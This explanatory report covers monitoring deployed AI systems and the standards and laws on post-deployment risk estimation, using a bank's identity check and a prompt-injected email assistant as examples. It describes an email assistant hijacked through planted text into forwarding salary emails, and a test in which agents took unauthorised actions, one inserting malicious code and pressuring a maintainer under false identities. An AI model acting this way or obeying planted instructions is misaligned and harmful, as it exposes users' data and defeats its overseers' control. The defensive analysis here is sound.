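There is little agreed guidance on how to monitor deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025, with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Participants said that trusted standards for monitoring were missing and that it was often unclear what to measure. Rao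 and colleagues did not measure how common each problem is, so their report is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often monitoring fails.

An assessor who reads only the security category may miss the first sign of an attack. That sign could be a drop in a model's accuracy, which comes under functionality, or an employee's decision to overrule a model, which comes under human factors.

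### What to record

The table suggests records for the account-opening check and for the email assistant that forwarded salary emails.

| Record | Account-opening check | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Document, selfie, route and number of earlier attempts | The employee's request and every message the assistant retrieved |
| Outputs | Both models' scores, with their versions and thresholds | The reply or refusal |
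| Tool calls | Requests to suppliers, including failed ones | Searches and outgoing messages, including blocked ones |
| Overrides | Cases where an employee reversed the models' decision, and why | Messages an employee approved or stopped |
| Confirmed attacks | Dates of attack and discovery, how the bank found out, and the loss | The planted text, what data left and who received it |

The bank needs both scores for every application because the final decision alone would not show whether the two models fail together. That accounted for the difference between a success rate of 2% and one of 10%. The bank also needs the failed attempts because the success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts.

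An agent's own report of what it did is weak evidence, since an attacker who controls the agent may also control the report. An executive of the security company Mitiga makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and recommends relying on logs that the agent cannot access. For the email assistant, one such log would be the mail server's list of outgoing messages.

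Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises making three lists before the first incident: an AI system's accounts and access keys, its data flows, and the ways it can fail. Without the first list, a company may shut down a hijacked agent but leave the attacker with a working key.

Records can also do harm. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that monitoring may infringe privacy and security, and a store of passport pictures would attract thieves. The bank could keep scores for everyone but pictures only for confirmed attacks, disputed cases and a random sample. It needs the random sample so that it can search applications that seemed genuine if someone later discovers a new kind of forgery.

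### When a vendor runs the model

Suppose the bank rents its face-match model from a vendor. The vendor knows when it changed the model and whether fraudsters are getting past it at other companies. The bank knows which accounts later turned out to be fraudulent. Neither can work out the attack success rate without the other's information.

Rao and colleagues describe the same split across the industry, with developers, hosts and providers each holding part of the information. They say it is unsettled who should monitor a system and who should fix what goes wrong, so in practice the contract has to specify both. The bank's contract should require the vendor to return a score and version number with each result, give notice before changing the model or its threshold, report attacks that have worked on other customers, and preserve its logs after an incident. The bank should tell the vendor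 which applications were fraudulent.

A vendor may have to withhold some information because its activity logs contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, or because it has promised other customers confidentiality. But a notice that fraudsters are replacing the camera feed on a particular version needs no personal data, and the bank and vendor can agree on its form in advance.

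If the vendor won't promise to announce changes, the bank can submit the same few hundred test pictures every week. A sudden shift in their scores suggests that the vendor has changed something. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, but the customer usually has the logs of its own mail, file storage and sign-in systems and can check the agent's actions there.

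### Events that force a reassessment

There is no accepted list of events that should prompt a new assessment, and Rao and colleagues describe this as an open question. Four events are strong candidates because each changes something in the bank's calculation.

- A new model version changes the success rate. The bank should rerun its tests through the app, even if the vendor reports better accuracy, because accuracy on ordinary inputs says little about attacks.
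- A new tool or data source changes the map of decision points. If the email assistant gains access to shared calendars, outsiders may be able to plant text in an invitation, and no earlier test covers that path.
- A published attack changes what attackers know and what they have to spend. The bank should try the method on its own system or record why it can't apply.
- A changed volume of attempts may mean that fraudsters have found something, or that they have moved elsewhere.

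Official guidance gives some support for revising an AI agent's risk estimate when an attack is published. Agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to assess agents continuously against evolving threat models, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

A volume trigger needs a numerical threshold, such as 125 attempts a week. At 5,000 attempts a year, the bank should see about 96 a week, and if attempts are independent, chance alone would rarely push the count above 125. But the bank can count only the attempts it recognises. If a method works 80% of the time, most attempts produce accounts that look genuine, so the weekly count of known attacks might hardly change while losses grow. The bank should therefore also look for approved applications that share an unusual feature, such as the same phone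 or the same wall behind the face. It should investigate sudden falls in the count too, since fraudsters may still be applying undetected.

### Updating the bank's success rate

The bank's tests covered 1,000 applications and gave a success rate of 2%. Its testers may not resemble real fraudsters, so the bank gives this estimate the weight of only 100 observations, as though it had seen 2 successes in 100 attempts.

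During the first months of use, the bank confirms 150 attacks, 9 of which succeeded in opening an account. The new estimate adds the old and new observations together:

(2 + 9) / (100 + 150) = 11 / 250 = 4.4%

Statisticians call the starting estimate a prior and this calculation a beta-binomial update. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 2.2% and 7.3%. For 5,000 ordinary attempts a year, the expected loss rises from $400,000 to $880,000.

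The estimate depends strongly on the weight given to the prior. It would be 29 / 1,150, or 2.5%, if the bank had counted all 1,000 test applications, and 6% if it had ignored the tests. No formula gives the right weight, so the bank should choose it before seeing the new data, so that nobody can pick a weight to get a convenient result.

Nine successes would also be surprising if the true rate were 2%. The bank would then expect 3 successes in 150 independent attacks, and would see 9 or more in only about one in 300 such periods. The tests may have missed a method that real fraudsters use, so the bank should examine the nine cases as well as update the average.

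So far the calculation assumes that the bank discovers every success. Suppose it discovers only 60% of them. The 9 known successes then represent about 15, and the 6 missing ones belong in both the successes and the total:

(2 + 15) / (100 + 156) = 17 / 256 ≈ 6.6%

The bank can estimate the 60% discovery rate by having testers open fraudulent accounts without warning the fraud team. If the team finds 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but with so few accounts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The success rate could then be from about 5% to 10%, before allowing for any other uncertainty. The testers' accounts also have to behave as a fraudster's would, with money moving through them, or the fraud team will have nothing to notice.

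Attacks also take time to discover. An account opened in March may look normal until June, so the most recent months seem safer than they were. Comparing accounts of the same age, such as all those opened six months ago, avoids this mistake.

The bank may also miss failed attacks, because it may mistake a rejected forgery for a bad photograph. If it recognises only half of the failures, the 141 it knows of become 282, and the estimate falls to 17 / 397, or 4.3%. This affects the expected loss less than it seems to, because counting a missed failure lowers the success rate but raises the number of attempts, and the number of fraudulent accounts stays the same. Counting missed successes does change that number, so the bank should put most of its effort into finding them.

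When the vendor replaces the face-match model, the evidence about the old one loses much of its value. The bank might keep its 4.4% estimate as a starting point but count it as 50 observations instead of 250. If 6 of the next 50 attacks succeed, the estimate becomes (2.2 + 6) / 100, or 8.2%. If the bank counted all 250 old observations, the estimate would be 5.7%, and the bank would be slower to see that the new model is worse.

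### Why attacks are hard to detect

To count confirmed attacks, the bank needs a correct label for each application, fraudulent or genuine. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found that such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. The bank may learn of a fraud only when the person whose name was used receives a letter about a debt.

Automatic alarms help, but most of their alerts can be false because genuine customers far outnumber fraudsters. At a 2% success rate, about 100 of the 12,000 accounts the bank opens in a year are fraudulent. An alarm that flags 90% of these and 2% of the genuine accounts would flag 90 fraudulent accounts and 238 genuine ones, so almost three quarters of its alerts would be false. Employees who see mostly false alerts may start to dismiss the real ones.

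The bank might instead try to detect altered pictures as they arrive and reject them. The difference in difficulty between rejecting these pictures and classifying them correctly is smaller than it looks. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector that is robust to changes of up to a given size can use it to build a classifier that is robust to changes of half that size.

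Suppose a detector and model together reject or correctly label any input within 4 units of a genuine one. An attacker now moves a genuine input by 2 units. The defender can classify the result by searching all inputs within 2 units of it for one that the detector accepts, then using the model's label for that input. The search must succeed, because the genuine input is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 units from the genuine input, so its label must be correct.

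People sometimes shorten this result to "detection is equivalent to robust classification", which leaves out two conditions. The classifier is robust only to changes half as large, and the search would take far too much computation to use in practice. Tramèr therefore recommends using the result to check claims that seem too good. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked, the claimed performance implied an inefficient classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. A buyer should be suspicious of a vendor that claims near-perfect detection, and should ask whether the testers tried attacks designed to fool the detector itself.

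The result applies only to detectors that examine the input. The fraud may still be caught by other means, such as a complaint from the victim or thirty accounts opened from one phone. These signs often appear after the money is gone, but a fraudster cannot remove them by adjusting the pixels of a selfie.

Attacks on agents can also be hard to detect and reproduce. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises NIST IR 8621, the report of a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection, because the malicious step happens while the model processes text. An AI system may also respond differently to similar conditions, so investigators may fail to reproduce an incident. For the email assistant, they would need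 the exact messages it retrieved and the model's version and settings, and they might still have to run the case many times.

### A proof about guardrails

If an attack gets through, the obvious response is to add a rule against it. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of such rules, or guardrails, can ever be complete. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. His main argument has four premises:

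- An organisation has a policy that treats certain prompts as unacceptable and blocks them.
- Prompts can be of any length, and the system has unlimited computing power.
- There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless question about the weather in front of it and telling the model to ignore that question.
- A guardrail works as a checker, which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

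Vassilev then considers the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is more than n bits long". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are unacceptable, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

A program could go through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement. This program consists of some fixed code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is 1,000,000 and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it output a prompt, a program much shorter than n bits would have produced that prompt, and the statement would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the program never outputs anything. The checker therefore cannot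 confirm the statement for any unacceptable prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This step is much weaker than the rest of the argument. The checker cannot confirm a certain fact about the length of programs, but a guardrail doesn't need that fact to block a prompt. By definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. And a policy of refusing everything would resist every adversarial prompt, though it would make the system useless.

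Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The proof has two cases, and in one of them the statement about program length is false for every unacceptable prompt. A checker that does not confirm a false statement is working correctly, so this case shows no weakness in the guardrails.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents a proof that no continuous defence wrapped around a model can eliminate all failures while preserving the model's usefulness. Continuous means roughly that the defence treats similar prompts similarly, and an assessor should check whether this holds for a filter that either blocks a prompt or passes it unchanged. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) proposes the related hypothesis that reducing residual risk makes a system less useful or harder to use. For instance, a strict filter may block a medical discussion because it resembles harmful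 content.

Vassilev's conclusion may well be true, since determined attackers have found a way past every model in large competitions, but it would not give an assessor the probability that an attack will succeed. Consider a door that opens with a single six-digit code. A stranger allowed three guesses has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of getting in, but if somebody posts the code online, the chance rises to nearly 100%, with no effort. Proving that a working code exists does not distinguish between these two cases.

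Vassilev points out that his proof does not show attackers how to find the prompts. He recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails, because a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones. The risk estimate only requires that the success rate never reach zero, and the bank's update already ensures this. Even if all 150 attacks had failed, its estimate would have been 2 / 250, or 0.8%.

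### Incidents without an attacker

An agent can also do harm without being told to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.

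On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such cases. Their title refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which US agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they can also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

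The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent is acting on a prompt injection or a planted backdoor. They define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

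Several of the practices would also suit an ordinary company's monitoring. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies suggest placing decoys, called canaries, that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They also advise testing the monitors by attacking them, setting a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails, and checking that logs and containment work before restarting.

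The Mitiga executive objects that the practices leave out the companies an errant agent may harm. The practices cover monitoring of the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network, but not of the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this subject, but the objection is fair in the case of the email assistant, which did all its damage through an account with legitimate access.

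NIST's longer-term plans keep a similar distinction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, citing IR 8621, reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to look at how its guidance on logs should change.

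An investigator may not know at first which of the two kinds of incident has occurred, because the email assistant's outgoing message looks the same in both. The retrieved messages usually show the cause, which is a good reason to keep them. Until they do, the company should record the cause as unknown.

The company should then count the two causes separately. Uninstructed actions can happen without an attacker and are likely to become more common as employees give the assistant more tasks, so the company should measure their rate per task and report it on a separate line in the assessment.

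## Checking what current standards and laws require after deployment

The bank revises its risk estimate to find out what fraud will cost. An assessor also needs to know whether any standard or law requires an organisation to revise its estimates.

The table compares three NIST documents, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually cited as EN 304 223, two international standards and the EU's AI Act. It shows whether each one requires or suggests that an organisation identify attacks on its AI system, estimate their likelihood, use data from operation, revise the estimate, and stay within a numerical limit. A step is "required" if an organisation must take it to follow the document or comply with the law, and "suggested" if it is optional.

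| Document | Identify attacks | Estimate likelihood | Use operating data | Revise the estimate | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | None; own tolerance |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | None; own tolerance |
| NIST control overlays (draft) | With control RA-3 | With control RA-3 | With control CA-7 | With control RA-3 | None |
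| EN 304 223 | Required | No | Logging required, analysis suggested | Threat analysis only: required for new settings, otherwise suggested | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required for risks in general | Required "where applicable" | Required, but the organisation chooses the data | Required | None; own criteria |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | None |
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Required | Required | Required | Required | Provider sets its own thresholds |

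### NIST's voluntary documents

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Attacks come under Measure 2.7, where the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. Under Map 5.1, the organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using past uses of similar systems, incident reports and other data. Either a rating such as "medium" or a figure such as the bank's 4.4% would satisfy the requirement for likelihood.

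Measure 2.4 covers monitoring the system in production. Measure 3.1 covers regularly tracking existing and emerging risks, partly from how the system performs in use, which amounts to revising the risk estimate. NIST prescribes no limit on risk, and the organisation sets its own risk tolerance under Map 1.5.

An organisation can leave out any of this. NIST tells users of the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

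NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596, 2025) applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI. Of its three focus areas, "Secure" is the one that matters for a deployed system. It covers the cybersecurity problems that arise when an organisation integrates an AI system into its environment, as Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains. The other two cover AI as a tool for defenders and as a tool for attackers.

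The Profile takes its structure from the Cybersecurity Framework, so the table's answers are based on that framework's outcomes. An organisation records threats (ID.RA-03), along with how likely those threats are to exploit a weakness and what the impact would be (ID.RA-04). It also monitors its systems (DE.CM), assesses how changes affect risk (ID.RA-07) and states its own risk tolerance (GV.RM-02).

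The Profile is still an early draft. NIST released it in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and announced plans for a fuller public draft later in 2026. NIST does not appear to have released that fuller draft by mid-November, so a contract that cites the Profile should give the date of the draft it uses.

The control overlays are further from completion. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of safeguards, adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers' own security. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026 to match US agencies' switch to the term "super intelligence". Older documents keep the old name, so finding all the project's documents requires searching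 for both names.

NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The latest document on the project's page is still an annotated January 2026 outline for predictive AI. According to NIST (2026), the outline's content will go into two later reports, IR 8605 and IR 8605A.

NIST has not settled the selection, so the table shows only what two existing controls would add. RA-3 requires an organisation to identify threats, determine the likelihood and magnitude of harm, and update the assessment at a frequency it chooses or after significant changes. CA-7 requires continuous monitoring, with measures the organisation chooses. US federal agencies already have to select controls from SP 800-53, so a finished overlay is likely to affect them more than it affects a private bank.

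### What EN 304 223 requires and recommends

ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and its drafting rules ban "must" except in quotations. For most post-deployment measures in EN 304 223, the choice between these two verbs determines whether the measure is required or only recommended.

Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage security risks. It also recommends that threat modelling cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference, and include regular reviews and updates. An operator who analysed threats only once, without considering membership inference, would not break any requirement in the provision, despite ignoring two of its recommendations.

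No provision requires an estimate of likelihood. ETSI defines risk assessment as identifying, analysing and mitigating potential threats, so a list of threats with a safeguard against each could qualify. Operators choose controls by considering cost and their own risk tolerance, among other things (5.1.3-1.3). Weighing cost sensibly seems to require some idea of how often an attack will succeed, but ETSI leaves that to operators.

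The standard also requires operators to log system and user actions (5.4.2-1), but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2). A company could therefore conform without ever analysing its logs.

ETSI is stricter about changes. It requires operators and developers to repeat the threat modelling for risks that arise from a new or updated setting (5.1.3-1.1), and to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use (5.2.3-3). They must also assess the risk of every permission the AI system has on other systems, and grant only those it needs (5.1.2-6). Under that provision, the company in the earlier example would have had to consider whether its email assistant needed to send mail to outside addresses.

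ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. It is a full European Standard but not a harmonised one. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. A provider that follows the standard therefore gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

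### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that identifies risks, assesses their consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and assesses their realistic likelihood "where applicable". The process must also produce consistent and comparable results when repeated. A bank that rated fraud "medium" one year and "4.4%" the next would have trouble showing that its results were comparable.

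The clause refers to risks in general. The guidance on operation and monitoring in Annex B mentions attacks on a model and gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as examples. An organisation can leave out the corresponding control in Annex A if it justifies the exclusion, so a certificate alone does not prove that anyone considered evasion attacks.

Under clause 8.2, the organisation must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Clause 9.1 requires it to monitor and measure, but lets it decide what. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, still listed the 2023 edition as the published one.

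ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on AI risk management. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and follows the same steps: identify risks (6.4.2), analyse consequences and likelihood (6.4.3), then monitor and review (6.6). It helps organisations work out how to meet clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, but a supplier cannot sensibly claim to be "certified to 23894", because it contains only recommendations and no requirements to check.

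### Articles 9, 15 and 72 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the only binding document in the table, and these three articles apply only to high-risk systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life, with regular review and updating. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate and evaluate them for the intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse. Since the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, an estimate that omits likelihood would be incomplete. Article 9(2)(c) also requires the provider to evaluate any further risks revealed by data gathered after the system goes on the market.

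Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and appropriate to the intended purpose, but the Act does not supply any numerical values. Article 9(3) limits these requirements to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information.

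Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

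Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to cover a system's level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so buyers should learn something about each. But the Act does not prescribe how to measure resistance to attack, though Article 15(2) tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. One provider could report results from replaying old attacks and another from an adaptive test, and a buyer might mistake the first system for the safer one.

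Once a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. According to the text on SpringLex (2024), monitoring must include interaction with other AI systems where relevant, which would apply to two models that fail together. The duty does not extend to sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement bodies that use a system, so the provider of a face recognition system for the police may know less about attacks on it than the provider of one for offices.

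The bank's account-opening check probably falls outside all three articles. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, excludes systems that only confirm people's claimed identities, and its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank also used a model to assess new customers' creditworthiness, that model would normally be high-risk.

Even then, the bank's expected loss of $400,000 a year would not count under Article 9, which protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The harm to someone whose name a fraudster used to take out a loan might count. An assessor who had calculated only the bank's losses would have to start again with the line for outside victims.

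### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them, partly because of delays in preparing standards, according to its recitals. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems under Annex III would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026.

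AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The Omnibus also changed the help providers will get with monitoring. The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of what the plan had to contain. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template. If the Commission takes until then, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use the guidance.

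EN 18286, the standard on quality management, supports Article 17, which requires a provider's procedures to include a risk management system and a monitoring system. Following the standard can help a provider set up those procedures, but the provider still has to show separately that its risks are acceptable and that its system resists attack.

Two drafts should eventually help with that. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, supports Article 9. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has clauses on estimating risk (6.3), evaluating the overall residual risk (10) and collecting and reviewing information after release (12). DIN opened the draft to public comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), so the text may well change.

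CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is the draft standard for Article 15(5) and went out for enquiry in May 2026. It has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the Act's five groups of attacks and flaws. Its testing chapter covers several matters described in earlier sections as missing elsewhere, including what the attacker knows (11.5.4), events in the life cycle that trigger a new test (11.2), and acceptance criteria (11.9). According to its scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its goal. If the final version does so, it would be the most demanding of the documents on attacks.

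The two drafts use the word "risk" differently. In prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC excludes risks faced by organisations. In prEN 18282, it defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident and mentions harm to an organisation in a note. An attack that cost a lender $1 million but hurt nobody else could therefore count as a serious cybersecurity risk under prEN 18282 but not as a risk under prEN 18228.

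The schedule is tight. The risk management draft relies on a third document, prEN 18229-1, for logging, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The Commission then has about six months to review the standard and cite it before the Annex III duties start. The draft's reference to prEN 18229-1 also needs correcting, because it describes the document as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026 the committee had split those subjects into three parts, and Part 1 now covers only logging.

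The new dates are fixed, so a late standard would not postpone the duties again. Providers would have to use their own evidence to show compliance, without the presumption of conformity.

### Process and result

The three NIST documents and the two ISO/IEC standards require or suggest only a process. An organisation can follow any of them even if attackers can easily beat its system, provided it has assessed and accepted the risk.

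EN 304 223 is mostly about process too, but provision 5.1.2-2 requires a result. Developers and operators shall ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI does not specify how many attacks, or how strong. Read literally, the provision would rule out every model in CAISI's red-teaming competition, since participants successfully attacked all 13. ETSI acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. In practice, the provision can only require systems to withstand attacks to a reasonable degree, and people will judge differently what is reasonable.

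The AI Act requires both a process and a result. Article 9 mainly describes the process, which ends in a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 15 sets the required result, an "appropriate" level of resistance throughout the system's life.

The bank's new face-match model raised the estimated attack success rate to 8.2%. EN 304 223 requires evaluating a new model before using it, but only recommends analysing the bank's logs. If the evaluation missed the new weakness, the bank could continue to conform without ever discovering the higher success rate.

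Under ISO/IEC 42001, replacing the model would normally be a significant change, so the bank would have to reassess the risk. It would compare the result with its own criteria. If those allowed an attack success rate of 10%, the bank could carry on, while a rival with a limit of 5% would have to act on the same result.

If the AI Act applied, monitoring would have to feed the new attacks into the risk assessment, and the provider would have to decide whether the remaining risk was still acceptable. An authority could also argue that 8.2% was not an appropriate level of cybersecurity, even if the provider had followed every step. The voluntary process documents give outsiders no similar ground for objecting.

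### The case for process requirements

There are good reasons for these documents not to set numerical limits. A common limit on the attack success rate would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, because the same rate can mean very different amounts of harm. At 2%, the bank expects 100 fraudulent accounts a year from 5,000 attempts, while a company that faced 50 attempts would expect one. Attacks on a spam filter that succeed 20% of the time might do less harm than either.

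Limits on attack success rates also go out of date because they depend on which attacks the test includes. A standard that allowed a 15% success rate on AgentDojo's older attacks would have passed an agent that CAISI's testers then hijacked 81% of the time with a new attack. Suppliers would also have a reason to train their models against only the listed attacks, and CEN-CENELEC or ETSI would need months or years to revise the list.

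General wording in a law stays applicable longer than a list of specific attacks. The list in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which legislators finished in 2024, doesn't mention prompt injection, but the duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs covers it. CEN-CENELEC could add definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection to the draft standard prEN 18282, along with a clause on threats to generative models (10.6), without waiting for the law to change.

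Defences also differ in maturity. CEN-CENELEC notes in the draft standard prEN 18282 that techniques are still evolving and not equally available for every kind of system. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. A fixed list of techniques would force some providers to adopt safeguards that don't suit their systems, and might discourage others from using better ones.

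This flexibility means that two organisations can follow the same process and accept very different risks, and outsiders may be unable to compare them. An organisation often saves money by setting a generous limit on acceptable risk, while the people it harms have no say in the choice. The AI Act reduces this problem by giving authorities a result to enforce, but "appropriate" will remain vague until the supporting standards, or decisions in actual cases, define it more precisely.

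These arguments are strong against a single numerical limit for all systems, but much weaker against requiring somebody to estimate likelihood or read the logs. Both are processes that work for a spam filter as well as for a bank, and a new attack changes their results without making the requirements obsolete.

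## Writing a deployment risk requirement into a standard

A standards committee that wants organisations to estimate how likely attacks are to succeed could draw on existing standards. Those for biometrics, security products and road vehicles already deal with deliberate attacks, and functional safety standards quantify the chance that equipment will fail. Some of their methods would work for machine learning, but others depend on conditions that machine-learning systems don't meet.

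### Error rates for fake biometrics

Holding a mask or a printed photograph up to a face-recognition camera is a presentation attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the standard for testing whether a system detects such attacks. It groups fakes made by the same method into one "species", and testers calculate a separate error rate for each species. To rate a system against attackers of a given ability, they use the error rate for the species that succeeds most often.

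ISO/IEC gives an example of why an average detection rate would be misleading. Two systems each face ten species of fake. The first detects 90% of the fakes overall, catching every fake from nine species and none from the tenth. The second detects 85% of the fakes from each species. An attacker who discovers the tenth species can get past the first system every time, so it is less secure despite its higher average.

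ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains how to measure these rates but doesn't set limits on them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set limits for organisations that check identities for US government services. For remote checks, fake biometrics must succeed less than 7% of the time in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. Software that checks documents may accept at most 10% of forgeries and reject at most 10% of genuine documents.

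These limits don't bind a private bank, but they cover much the same tasks as the two models in the account-opening check. The forgery model passes 20% of fraudulent applications and the face match passes 10%, so on a rough comparison the bank would exceed both limits. Yet only 2% of fraudulent applications pass both models. A rival whose models passed 9.9% and 6.9% would meet both limits, but if every fraudulent application that passed its face match also passed its forgery model, 6.9% would succeed. A committee that limits each model separately could therefore approve the weaker of two systems.

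NIST states the 7% limit as a plain rate and doesn't ask for a confidence interval, so a system can pass on a sample too small to show that its true rate is below 7%. A tester who gets 3 of 50 masks past a system measures 6%, which is under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. If no masks got past, 42 attempts would be enough to support a claim that the rate is below 7%.

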